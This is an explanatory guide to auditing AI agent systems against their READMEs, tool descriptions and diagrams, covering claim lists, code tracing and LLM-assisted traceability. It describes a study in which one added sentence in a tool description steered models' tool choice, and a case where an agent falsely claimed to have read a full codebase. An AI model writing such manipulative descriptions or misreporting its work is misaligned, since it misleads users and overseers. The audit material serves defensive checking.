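# Checking an AI agent system against its documentation: code, tests and observed behaviour

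## What an agent system's documentation claims, and what can count as evidence

An agent system is software in which one or more language models choose actions, such as calling a tool, editing a file or passing work to another agent. Its developers describe it in a README (the introductory page of a code repository), in architecture diagrams, in the short texts attached to each tool and on product pages. Auditing the system against its documentation means checking whether each claim in those descriptions is true of the software. The documentation and the software often disagree. In *SkillConsist* (2026), reviewers found mismatches between documentation and code in 259 of the 500 most-downloaded packages on ClawHub, a public library of add-ons for agents.

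### The parts of an agent system

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs ordinary code around it, called the harness, to act on anything. The harness runs a loop: it builds a prompt, sends it to the model, runs any tool call the model returns, appends the result to the conversation and repeats until a stopping condition holds. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarises this as "Agent = Model + Harness". The definition of "harness" is not yet settled, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes. Some writers include prompts, tools and memory, while *Phronix* (2026) treats them as separate parts that the harness coordinates. The narrower definition, code only, works better for an audit because an auditor can rely on code in ways that nobody can rely on a prompt.

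Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* that the harness of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, has more than 196,000 lines. They studied ten widely used systems, five with a single agent and five with several. On average, about 22% of the lines depended, directly or through other code, on something the model had returned. This makes an auditor's job somewhat easier, because they can read the rest like any other program.

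Besides the model and the harness, an agent system has other components, meaning parts that the documentation describes separately. Prompts contain standing instructions. Tools are functions that the model can request, such as a web search or a database query. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the harness loads when a task needs it. Memory holds notes from earlier sessions. *RocketSmith* (2026) defines a subagent as a child agent with its own prompt, subset of tools and context window (the text a model can take in at one time); the parent receives a summary of the child's final answer. A diagram with separate boxes for a planner, a critic and a writer doesn't show whether they are three different models or one model with three prompts.

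Component names can also mislead. In the harness that *Harness^2* (2026) describes, every component is a file. The "Guardrails" component is guardrails.md, a text file of constraints that goes into the model's context at every call. These constraints are instructions that the model may or may not follow, but someone who sees "guardrails" on a diagram may well picture code that blocks forbidden actions.

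### The documents

READMEs and architecture diagrams are for people who might use or change the system, and product pages are for people who might pay for it. Several other documents also serve as input to language models.

Tool descriptions are the most common of these. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name, a text description and a schema for its inputs. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) is a tool named get_weather, described as "Get current weather information for a location". A skill has a file named SKILL.md, with a header that gives its name, purpose and dependencies and a body that gives steps, constraints and expected results (Fan, Wang and colleagues, *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, 2026). Coding agents also use context files, usually AGENTS.md or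 CLAUDE.md, which describe how a repository is organized and give rules for changing it.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another, whose operator publishes an agent card describing it. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* requires a name, a description, a version, a list of interfaces and a list of "skills", which here means advertised abilities, not folders. The delegating side does not see the remote agent's tools, memory or model. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a builder's guide from the foundation that hosts the protocol, calls the examples in the skills field "closer to product copy than to documentation".

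Text given to the model is both a claim about the system and a working part of it. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) added one sentence to a tool's description, saying that it was the most effective function for the purpose and should be called whenever possible, but did not change the function itself. When GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B were offered this tool alongside an identical one with the original description, they used the edited one more than seven times as often. Newer models may be less affected, but an auditor still has to record a tool description twice, as a claim to check and as an input that alters behaviour.

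### Five types of capability claim

A capability claim is a statement in the documentation about what the system has, does, achieves or never does. For example, a research assistant's README might claim that the system has a critic agent (existence), that the critic checks each citation (mechanism), that the system writes reports (function), that 95% of the citations are correct (performance), and that the system never sends the user's files out (prohibition). Each claim can be true even if the next one is false.

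A module's name can lead readers to assume that the code implements the mechanism it names. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, audited an open-source system whose documentation lists 25 modules with names from cognitive science. One was a "global workspace", named after a theory in which modules compete to have their content broadcast to the others, so different content should produce different results. The auditors tried 200 different contents and got the same score, 0.3867, every time, which showed that the module did not implement the mechanism. In 18 of the 25 modules, the computed value never reached any output. Language-model agents reached those verdicts by reading the code, with no second rater, but experiments on 11 of the modules contradicted none of them.

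A component's failure to do what its documentation claims does not prove that its mechanism is fake. The same system's planner contains a genuine search algorithm, yet it could not solve the example in its own documentation. It started from complexity 12 with a target of 5 and stalled at 7. After the auditors repaired five defects, its success rate on a suite of 36 tasks rose from 0.028 to 1.000.

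Performance claims include a number, as in "95% of the citations are correct", which means little until someone specifies which reports count, which model wrote them and who decides whether a citation is correct. A few bad runs could make that claim false, while "the system writes reports" would still be true.

Prohibitions in documentation deserve particular suspicion. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked statements in context files about where files and folders are, and rules about which parts of the code must not import which others. They estimate that about 2% of the location statements were real errors. Of the 184 import rules, 18% were already broken when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The researchers attribute this to such rules often describing the architecture a team wants. The rules they studied concern imports,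 not user data, but a "never" in a README may equally record an intention.

### Described, implemented, observed

An auditor compares what the documentation describes, what the code and configuration implement, and what the system does when it runs. Any two of these can agree while the third differs.

An agent's behaviour can depart from both its documentation and its code, even when those two agree. Suppose the agent card says the agent can look up current weather conditions, and the code contains a working tool for this. When a user asks about Tokyo, the agent describes the climate in general terms and never calls the tool. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes this case and calls it "parametric override", meaning that the answer comes from what the model learned in training.

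*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool whose description mentions only a weather query. The tool's code also saves the city to a local history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. When the tool runs, its behaviour matches the code but not the description.

Finally, suppose a developer never connected the live service, and the code returns a stored reply of 22 degrees and partly cloudy. On a mild afternoon the demonstration would match the card, and only reading the code would reveal that the reply was stored. Similarly, one of the 25 modules that Chen and colleagues audited reported every action as a success when it had no connection to an outside environment.

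Shi and colleagues put the comparison of description and code into a formula. For a given tool, let Φ_claim be the functionality that its description conveys and Φ_act the functionality that its code realises; let Ψ_claim be the effects on the environment that the description discloses and Ψ_act the effects that the code produces when it runs. The tool is inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

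A tool's functionality has to match its description in both directions, but its effects only have to stay within what the description discloses. A description that warns of a file write therefore passes even if the write never happens. The definition concerns effects at run time, but Shi and colleagues' checker infers them from source code. This may do little harm for a single tool. In a whole agent system, the outcome also depends on a model, so the auditor has to separate what the code implements from what was observed.

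### Kinds of evidence

Documents show what the developers claim, but they cannot confirm that the claims are true. Contradictions in the documents can still reveal errors without a check of the code. Fan and colleagues found a charting skill whose documentation gives version 6 of a software library in one passage and version 7.9.0 in another, so at least one passage is wrong. An agent's report on its own work is also a claim, not confirmation. In a case from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the model Claude Fable 5 told a user that it had read a service's full source code. The transcript showed that it had opened 41 of 100 files, and it missed all four defects that the researchers had planted.

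Code can establish whether a component exists and, where the mechanism is ordinary code, how it works. Configuration determines which model, tools and permissions the system uses, so the same code under two configurations can amount to two different systems. Both are weaker evidence when a feature is implemented as an instruction to the model, because the code shows that the harness sends the instruction but not whether the model follows it. In *CodeCompass* (2026), the system prompt explicitly told a coding agent to call a certain tool before editing any file, but the agent never called it in 51 of 88 runs.

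A passing test shows that the code gave the expected result on the test's inputs. If the test replaces the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared answer, it may show that the harness handles that answer properly, but it shows nothing about the model.

A run log records the model outputs, tool calls and results of one execution, in order. It is the best evidence of what happened in that run, but it can miss actions that the documentation prohibits. For example, the log may show a call to a weather tool and the tool's reply, but not an analytics report that the tool's own code sent. To detect that report, an auditor needs the tool's source code or a record of network traffic.

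Measured behaviour comes from running the system on chosen tasks and scoring the results. Performance claims and most function claims need this evidence. It cannot confirm that the system never does something, since the next run might be the exception.

| Claim | What can confirm it | What can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: there is a critic agent | Code together with the configuration that loads it; a run log containing the critic's calls | A search of the code and configuration in use that finds no critic |
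| Mechanism: the critic checks each citation | Code that forces the check and uses its result; for a check by the model, run logs and measurement | Code with no such step; one run log with an unchecked citation |
| Function: the system writes reports | Runs on tasks of the kind claimed | Repeated failure on such tasks; code that lacks a necessary step |
| Performance: 95% of citations are correct | Measurement on a stated sample with a stated scoring rule | The same measurement with a clearly different result |
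| Prohibition: the system never sends files out | Code or permissions that close every route, whatever the model outputs | One recorded transfer; code that makes one on a path the system uses |

Even the entries for code and configuration hold only if the auditor has the version people actually run. Agreement among documents, code and tests is still weak evidence of behaviour.

### Who carries out such audits

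Buyers often have the least evidence to work with. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as it stood at the end of 2025. It found that 23 were fully closed and that the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results. A buyer of a closed product can read the documents and measure behaviour, but largely has to take the seller's word for claims of existence and mechanism unless the buyer negotiates access to code or logs.

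Developers audit the tools and skills they reuse because they inherit any faults, and a fault in a popular skill spreads to many systems. They are in the easiest position to audit because they usually have the source code.

A different difficulty for reviewers of research software is that developers rarely state what would count against their claims. In *The Testability Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 59 repositories that advertise a "cognitive architecture" and found only one with runnable criteria that its own claims could fail. They propose that reviewers ask for a path in the released code to each advertised mechanism. This modest request would establish whether the mechanism exists and give the reviewer a place to start checking how it works.

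Regulators and policymakers approach this issue through disclosure. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is falling short and that structured requirements may be necessary. Such requirements would produce more documents to check.

Agents rely on descriptions more heavily than any human reader, because they choose tools and other agents from the text alone and cannot see the code. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which faults in how a description presents a tool's function had the largest effect on which tool models selected, at 11.6%. The Model Context Protocol guidance is to treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it leaves open how to establish that a server deserves trust. Agent cards are no more reliable. Red Hat points out that they exist for discovery and routing, and that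 nothing in the delegation chain detects an agent that declares one capability and executes another. Whoever connects the agents therefore has to check for this beforehand.

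## Turning the documentation into a list of checkable claims

An audit starts with a claim list, a table in which each row holds one statement from the documentation that could turn out to be false. To build it, the auditor collects the documents, settles which version to audit, splits sentences into single claims, gives each claim a type, writes down what would refute it and ranks the claims by what depends on them. This should happen before anyone reads the code closely, because an auditor who already knows what the code does will be tempted to interpret a vague sentence in whatever way the code satisfies.

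### Collecting the documents and fixing the version

Developers make claims in many places besides the README: tool descriptions, skill files, agent cards, release notes, privacy policies, demonstration videos and the product's on-screen text. The auditor saves a dated copy of each source, since web pages change without notice. Staufer and colleagues archived every web source they linked in the 2025 AI Agent Index. A claim that appears in five documents gets one row with five sources. The repetition isn't extra evidence for the claim, because developers copy text from page to page.

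Where two documents disagree, each version gets its own row. For example, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, has a testing policy that caps the cost of a run on its "semi-private" tasks at $10,000. Its results page *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists one such run at $26,098. The cap may be left over from older, cheaper benchmarks, but an outsider can't tell whether it is.

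Next, the auditor records which version of the system is being checked, because a claim may be true of one version and false of another. For an open repository, the record includes the commit (the identifier of one saved state of the code), the exact model, the prompts, the tools and permissions, and settings such as token limits. ARC Prize writes a similar configuration file for each model it tests, with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits. If the agent system has memory, the auditor also records what the memory contains at the start, since a copy that has stored a hundred old reports may behave differently from a fresh install.

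The model can also change during a run. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that switches to a different set of trained weights after six hours, so a single model name would cover only part of its run. If a hosted product has no public commit, the auditor records the date, the subscription tier and any version number on the screen. The auditor later needs to check separately whether the recorded version is the one people actually use.

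### Splitting a sentence into claims

Take this README sentence, invented for the purpose:

> Five agents plan, research, write and check any report, learn from past work and never send your files to third parties.

Each row should contain one claim that can be false even if the claims in the other rows are true. By that rule, the sentence gives ten rows, which cover four of the five claim types. It contains no performance claim, because its only number is the number of agents.

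| No. | Claim | Type | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system has five agents | Existence | A configuration that loads a different number |
| 2 | An agent plans each report and the later steps use the plan | Mechanism | A route through the code on which the plan goes nowhere |
| 3 | An agent researches each report by consulting sources | Mechanism | One complete run log of a finished report with no search and no file read |
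| 4 | The system writes reports | Function | Repeated failure on ordinary report tasks |
| 5 | It can do so for any report | Function | Repeated failure on one kind of report within the stated scope |
| 6 | An agent checks each report before delivery | Mechanism | One delivered report that no agent checked |
| 7 | The system stores something from finished work | Mechanism | A memory store that stays unchanged after a finished report |
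| 8 | It reads the stored material during later work | Mechanism | Code in which no later step opens the store |
| 9 | The stored material changes later reports | Function | No difference, over repeated runs, between reports made with and without it |
| 10 | The system never sends users' files to third parties | Prohibition | One recorded transfer, or code that makes one on a path in use |

Each row in a working claim list also needs the claim's original wording, with its document and date, the scope and configuration it covers, and a rank. The columns for the trace link and the verdict stay blank at this stage. The trace link records which code or test is supposed to support the claim.

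The original wording has to stay in the table because the restated claim is the auditor's interpretation of it. "Five agents plan, research, write and check" could mean that every agent does all four jobs or that each agent does one, in which case one agent is left without a job. The auditor can ask the developers which they meant, but should not count on an answer. When Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries in the Index, the developers of only four of the 30 agents sent substantive comments. If the developers don't answer, the auditor should use the reading that an ordinary user would rely on and note the choice.

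A second person should then compare the list with the documents. The Index's annotators did this for every entry and resolved discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields. They were filling in fixed fields, which is easier than splitting prose into claims, so an auditor should expect more disagreement.

### "Any", "learn" and "third parties"

The claim about "any report" in row 5 needs a scope. Taken literally, it can be refuted with a request for a 900-page report in a language the model barely handles, but that refutation isn't useful. The auditor should first look for a scope in the documentation's examples, supported file types, length limits and languages. If all the examples are market summaries of under twenty pages, the auditor narrows row 5 to such summaries and must state the same limit in the verdict. If the documentation doesn't indicate a scope, the auditor sets one and labels it as the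 auditor's own.

"Learn" takes up three rows because the process can fail at three points. The system may save no notes, it may save them to a folder that no later step reads, or the harness may load the old notes into the prompt without affecting the model's output. Only row 9 concerns an effect on the reports, and testing it takes repeated runs with the store full and with it empty, because a model's output can vary between runs even when the store is unchanged. A changed report may be no better than the old one, so if the developers mean that reports improve, that is an eleventh claim, and testing it requires a measure of quality.

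Frieder's description of learning could go into a claim list almost unchanged. The agents play unfamiliar games and learn during the test only through the context and their own files, where they record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The files persist when a context window ends, and no weights are trained on the test games. An auditor can look for the files, check that later contexts draw on them, and search the code for any step that trains weights on the test games.

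The auditor may be able to show that row 10 is false before reading much code. If the system uses a model hosted by another company and puts the text of a file into the prompt, that text reaches a third party. The configuration and one recorded prompt are enough to show this. The arrangement is common, since almost all the agents in the Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and mostly only the companies behind such models run their own. The row remains undecided if the agent's developer also operates the model, or if the model runs on the user's machine.

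The developers may reply that they meant only advertisers, or that the model provider has agreed to keep no data. Either may be true, but each is a different claim and needs its own row. ARC Prize words its position more carefully. It requires zero-data-retention agreements from the providers whose models it tests, but acknowledges that some leakage is still possible, so it calls the tasks it sends them "semi-private".

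"Files" also needs a definition. Shi and colleagues give the example of a tool that searches local files and also uploads the user's query to a remote server. No file leaves the machine, but the query might contain a client's name. A research agent that turns a confidential draft into web searches creates the same problem. The auditor should state whether row 10 covers excerpts, summaries and search queries, or list them separately.

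### Claims that name nothing observable

Some descriptions are too vague to check. Shi and colleagues give the example "Process local files", which could describe a tool that searches, renames, compresses or deletes files. They classify this as a type of inconsistency called "ambiguous functionality" and define it as the lack of a unique Φ_claim, the functionality that a description conveys, which leaves nothing definite to compare with the code. Treating vagueness as an inconsistency makes sense for tool descriptions because models rely on them so heavily. For a vague claim in a README, "not checkable as written" is a fairer entry than "false".

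Before using that label, the auditor should search the other documents for a more specific statement of the same claim and list that instead. If there is none, the vague row does not count in the system's favour, but it stays in the table because deleting it would make the documentation look more precise than it is.

An auditor can usually replace "autonomous" with something observable. Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role, from L1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to L5, where the user only watches. One product can span several levels, since its ordinary chat may be at L1 and its "deep research" mode at L3 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. So the auditor looks for statements about which actions the system takes without asking, in which modes it does so,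 and whether the user can stop it midway.

To be checkable, a claim that a system is "self-improving" must specify what changes (the model's weights, the prompts, stored notes or the system's own code), what triggers the change and which result gets better. If the documents contain none of these details, the auditor should not add them. If the system fails a measure the auditor invented, the developers can fairly object that they never promised to meet it.

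Roadmap items written in the present tense need different treatment because they can be checked. For example, "Learns from past work" might describe a feature that the developers plan to add next spring. The release notes, issue tracker or roadmap page will often show this. The auditor records the claim as false for the version being audited, since anyone who installs it today gets no learning, and notes the plan as the likely explanation. Features that the documents mark as "planned" are not capability claims and stay off the list.

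### Why a performance claim needs its configuration

ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The entry, dated November 17, 2026, covers two models, Astra and Sol, and doesn't specify a harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra reached 100% only with a "provider adapter", a harness that uses features OpenAI built for its own models, and scored about 30 points lower without it. The claim "GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3" is therefore true only when the model runs with the adapter.

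The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. With the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's fuller results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra show that the harness alone is not enough to identify a score:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
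|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the choice of effort moves the score by 45 points. With the adapter it moves it by about three.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about this in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI reported in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that it could triple the score, and argued that a benchmark always measures the setup along with the model. ARC Prize answered that a fair comparison requires the same settings for everyone. It now publishes both kinds of result and treats them as answers to different questions. Its summary list still shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6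 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in one column, although the scores come from different harnesses.

The relevant score for an audit is the one measured with the configuration that the audited system uses. If the developers quote the 100% in a README but their system's harness discards the model's reasoning between calls, they are quoting a different system's score.

A row for a performance claim should name the benchmark and task set, the model and its reasoning effort, the harness, the tools, the limits on time and hardware, and the number of runs. ARC Prize, for example, uses a single run instead of an average. Frieder gives many of these details for a score of 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3: the public leaderboard, a named open model, one graphics card and nine hours. The row should also record that this was the highest-scoring submission, because the best of several attempts tends to score higher than the next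 one will.

### Ranking the claims

An auditor rarely has time to check every row equally well, so the claims that people rely on most should come first. For a law firm that uploads client documents, row 10 is at the top. Row 6 probably comes next, since a lawyer who believes an agent has checked the report may not check it themselves. Unless the seller charges per agent, row 1 belongs near the bottom, because hardly anything else depends on there being exactly five agents. Another user might rank the rows differently, so the list should say which user it is for.

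Some claims also depend on others. If row 7 fails and the system stores nothing, rows 8 and 9 fail with it, so checking row 7 first saves work. Rows that nobody gets to should stay in the list, marked "not checked".

### When no code is public

Staufer and colleagues ran no experiments. They tried to fill 45 fields for each of the 30 agents and found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Safety fields were empty much more often (135 of 240). Only Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in one. Some developers may have published more since the end of 2025.

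| What the public documentation contained | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Open code for the harness or agent framework | 7 |
| Support for the Model Context Protocol | 20 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Isolation of the agent from the rest of the computer | 9 |
| Capability benchmark results | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Third-party safety testing | 3 |

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a system. It matters to an auditor whether a card covers the agent or only the underlying model, because safety results for a model alone apply to a different configuration. The choice of harness matters for the same reason. The count of four comes from the paper's main findings, but one of its case studies mentions only two.

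An auditor without access to the code can still write the whole claim list, because the claims come from documents. The Index's labels are worth copying. "None found" means the annotators found no public information, "None" means they confirmed the thing does not exist, and "Not applicable" means the field is irrelevant to that agent. For example, four agents had no documented way to stop them, but they may still have had a stop button.

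Besides function and performance, an outsider can check a few mechanisms. ChatGPT Agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests, which the receiving website can verify against a public key. But an outsider with only a user account can't see how many agents the system runs, or where a file goes after it reaches the company's server. The auditor marks those claims "needs access" and writes down exactly what to request, such as the configuration, a run log or a list of the companies that receive data. HubSpot reports that a security firm, PacketLabs, ran penetration tests on Breeze, but publishes neither the method nor the results. The auditor would record only the claim that a test took place, and would request the test report.

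## Tracing each claim to the code that should implement it

The claim list for the invented report system has ten rows and an empty column for trace links. Each link must be precise enough that another person can open the same lines of code, prompt or test. To fill in each row, the auditor looks for candidate code, confirms that it can run in the default configuration, follows its result until that result changes something, and then classifies the claim.

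### From a claim to an effect

It is natural to start by searching for the component's name, but the search can miss a component that exists. A critic agent may exist only as a configuration entry that points to a prompt, so searching the program files for "critic" finds nothing. The search can also find a component that doesn't do what its name suggests, such as the "global workspace" that returned the same score for every content.

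Searching from both ends works better. The auditor starts at the command users run or the button they press and follows the calls forward, then starts at the promised effect and works backwards. In row 6 (an agent checks each report before delivery), the effect is delivery, so the auditor finds every line that hands a report to the user and reads the code that must run before it.

Code is reachable if a chain of calls leads to it from an entry point that people use, with the settings they use. Repositories contain plenty of unreachable code, because a default setting turns it off or nothing calls it any more. A tool must also be on the list that the harness sends the model, since the model can normally request only the tools on that list. Even a complete, well-tested tool may be missing from it. Often the quickest check is to add a log line to the function and run the system once. If the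 line appears, the code is reachable, but if it doesn't, the auditor still has to read the conditions that lead to the code, because a different input might reach it.

Even when the code that implements a claim is reachable, some paths may bypass it. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScribe, an open-source tool in which an author agent translates scientific code and a reviewer agent checks the result. By default, the harness runs at most five cycles of writing and reviewing. If the author agent reports that the work is complete, the harness stops early and skips the last review. The claim "a reviewer checks every result" would therefore be false, because the author agent's own output can trigger the skip. This matters little in CodeScribe, whose developers require a person to approve each stage,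 but it would be a serious gap in a system that copied the loop without the human approval.

The auditor should next check whether the critic's output affects the report. Suppose the harness calls the critic, writes its list of objections to a log, and then delivers the report unchanged. Row 6 is then literally true but of no use to a lawyer who relies on it, and the auditor should record both facts.

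The auditor can now put the claim into one of four classes:

| Class | What the auditor finds for "an agent checks each report before delivery" |
|---|---|
| Code-enforced | On every path to delivery, the harness calls the critic and holds the report until the critic has answered |
| Prompt-delegated | The writer's prompt contains "Have the critic check the report before you deliver it", and no code makes this happen |
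| Stubbed | A function named check_report returns "approved" whatever report it receives |
| Absent | No code, prompt or setting in the audited version starts a check |

Some claims belong to two classes. For example, code can force a call to the critic on every report, but no code can guarantee that the critic, which is a model, will detect a false citation. The auditor splits such a row and classifies the call and the quality of the check separately. If a feature works but is turned off by default, the auditor records it as "absent by default", with the name of the setting that enables it and the class that applies when it is on.

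A usable trace link gives the file, function and lines at the recorded commit, the settings required for that code to run, and the path to it from the entry point. An "absent" entry also needs evidence, so the auditor records the search terms and the places searched. Developers can then point to anything the search missed.

### Comparing the architecture diagram with the code

An architecture diagram makes many claims at once, since every arrow is one. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, developed a way to check all the arrows together. An engineer supplies the diagram, uses a tool to extract relations such as function calls from the source code, and writes a map that assigns source files to boxes in the diagram. Let H be the set of arrows in the diagram. Let M be the set of arrows that results from replacing both ends of each extracted relation with the boxes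 they belong to. Then

convergences = H ∩ M, divergences = M \ H, absences = H \ M.

A convergence is an arrow that appears in both the diagram and the code, a divergence is one that appears only in the code, and an absence is one that appears only in the diagram.

In the main example, an expert on Unix memory management drew the structure he expected to find in NetBSD, a Unix system of about 250,000 lines that he didn't know. The code contained more than 15,000 extracted calls, but a map of seven lines was enough because each line could assign a whole directory or a pattern of file names to a part of his structure. In an hour he ran and interpreted several comparisons. One divergence was a set of calls from the file system to the pager, the part that moves memory pages to and from disk. He concluded that his diagram was incomplete and the code wasn't wrong, because the file system contained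 optimisations that relied on information from the pager. The method also worked on Microsoft Excel, which had over a million lines, although the map there grew to almost 1,000 entries over four weeks.

Engineers still use the approach. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) applies it to a deployment plan and facts recovered from a running cluster of servers.

For an agent system, function calls are often the wrong relation to extract. Murphy and colleagues warn that their comparison ignores meaning, so the engineer has to pick a relation that matches what the arrows stand for. In many agent systems, the harness calls each agent in turn and no agent calls another. Comparing the arrows with a call graph would then mark every arrow between agents as an absence. These arrows usually mean that one agent's output goes into another's prompt, so the auditor should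 extract that data flow.

Suppose the invented README also has a diagram, in which six arrows connect five agents: a planner, a researcher, a writer, a critic and an archivist. The archivist keeps the memory, a role not previously assigned to the fifth agent.

| Link | What the code contains | Result in the default configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Planner to researcher: the plan | The plan goes into the researcher's prompt | Convergence |
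| Researcher to writer: notes | The notes go into the writer's prompt | Convergence |
| Writer to critic: the draft | Present, behind a "review" setting that is off | Absence |
| Critic to writer: objections | Present, behind the same setting | Absence |
| Writer to archivist: the finished report | The archivist saves a summary to the store | Convergence |
| Archivist to planner: lessons from past work | Nothing reads the store | Absence |
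| Researcher to web search (not in the diagram) | Search queries built from the user's files | Divergence |

With the default settings, the comparison shows three convergences and three absences. If the auditor had ignored the settings, it would have shown five convergences and one absence, and the diagram would have looked nearly right. The auditor can now answer several rows of the claim list. The system stores something (row 7) but never reads it (row 8), so the stored material can't change later reports (row 9). What row 6 describes is absent by default. The claim in row 1 also fails, because the harness loads only four agents when "review" is off.

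Before recording the memory link as an absence, the auditor has to rule out an incomplete map, which Murphy and colleagues name as a possible cause of absences. In an agent system, the planner's prompt might also tell it to open the memory folder with its ordinary file tool. A search for code that reads the store would miss this instruction, so the auditor also searches the prompts.

The table needs to be read in both directions. Starting from the claims reveals overclaims, such as the lessons from past work, but finding undeclared behaviour, such as the web search link, requires starting from the code. That link supports row 3, because it shows how the researcher consults sources, but it could contradict row 10 if that row covers search queries.

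A practical list for the backward reading contains only effects: network requests, file writes and deletions, commands passed to the operating system, and tools offered to the model. For each effect, the auditor looks for the row that discloses it. A large harness has too many functions to match every one to a claim, and most functions don't need a claim.

### How well language models find the links

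A language model can do much of the searching, and how far to trust it depends on which mistake would matter. A false link wastes a few minutes of the auditor's time on the wrong file, but a missed link can lead the auditor to mark an existing feature "absent".

Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability*, tested three models on two open-source projects that began after the models' training data ended. They divided the documentation into 144 segments and made 800 links by hand from these to classes, methods and attributes. They then gave each model one segment at a time, together with all the candidate code.

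The researchers scored the models by precision (the share of reported links that are right), recall (the share of true links reported) and F1, which combines the two. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 79.4% on one project and 80.4% on the other. The best conventional methods, which compare words or numerical representations of text, reached 54.2% and 69.3%, even after tuning on the test data. Claude's precision was 95.3% and 87.0%, but its recall was only 68.0% and 74.8%, so it missed between a quarter and a third of the links.

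The models also had to explain each link. Another model judged the explanations for the correct links and rated between 42.9% and 71.1% of them fully correct, depending on the project and the model that wrote them. More than 97% were at least partly correct. Most of the faults were omissions. For example, one explanation said that a function "retrieves results" but not that it returns them in pages. An auditor needs such details because a claim is often wrong about a condition or an exception.

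More than half of Claude's false links came from unsupported assumptions, often about names. For example, it wrongly assumed that the class CosineStrategy inherited from ChunkingStrategy. Other false links were phantom links, which pointed to code that the documentation mentioned but that was not among the candidates. A script can remove most phantom links by checking that each named function exists. A person has to open the file to catch wrong assumptions about names.

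These results probably overstate how well the models would perform as audit tools. True links made up a large share of the possible pairs, about 20% in one project and 6% in the other. The researchers also excluded every segment that had no matching code, so they never tested whether a model can recognise that nothing implements a claim, which is what an auditor most wants to know.

In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on three projects where only 1% to 5% of requirement-file pairs were true links. The usual method retrieves the 20 files whose text is most similar to the requirement, then asks a model to judge them. On average, the retrieved files contained only 59.5% of the true links, and no later step could recover the rest. For a feature that lets tourists leave feedback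 on a site, existing methods found only the two of six relevant files whose vocabulary resembled the description.

Giving GPT-5 the whole repository, with an instruction to prefer false links to missed ones, raised recall to 80.9%, but precision fell to 17.8%. When two agents argued for and against each file and a third decided, precision rose to 24.5% and recall dropped to 71.0%. The whole-repository search is the better choice for an auditor who suspects that a claim has no code, even though more than four in five of its suggestions are wrong. It still missed about a fifth of the links, so an empty result isn't enough to label a claim "absent". Models newer than GPT-5 may miss fewer.

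*R2Code* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) splits a requirement into its intent, actions, conditions and outputs, and scores each part against a matching aspect of the code. For example, it compares conditions with changes to variables. Its F1 averaged 0.73 across five datasets, while the best alternative on each dataset averaged 0.68. Conditions matched worst, so claims that contain words like "each" or "before delivery" may be harder to trace.

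*R2Code* also has the model explain each link, but it checks the explanation only against the requirement, not against the code, so an invented explanation that repeats the requirement could pass. The paper's figures also need some caution, because on one dataset it reports a recall of 0.705, but its cost table counts all 1,156 true links as found. The splitting is still worth doing by hand, because it makes the auditor look for the condition separately from the action.

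Language models can also help build the mapping between architecture and code that a reflexion model needs. In *Who's Who?*, Fuchss, Liu and colleagues (2025) used them to extract component names from architecture documents and code, then linked the two through those names. The links had an F1 of 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 obtained with hand-built architecture models.

The auditor should give the model one claim at a time. When Alor and colleagues submitted all the documentation in one request, recall fell below 3%, probably because the model could not output a long enough list. The auditor should then open every file the model suggests and search the code for the effect the claim describes before writing "absent".

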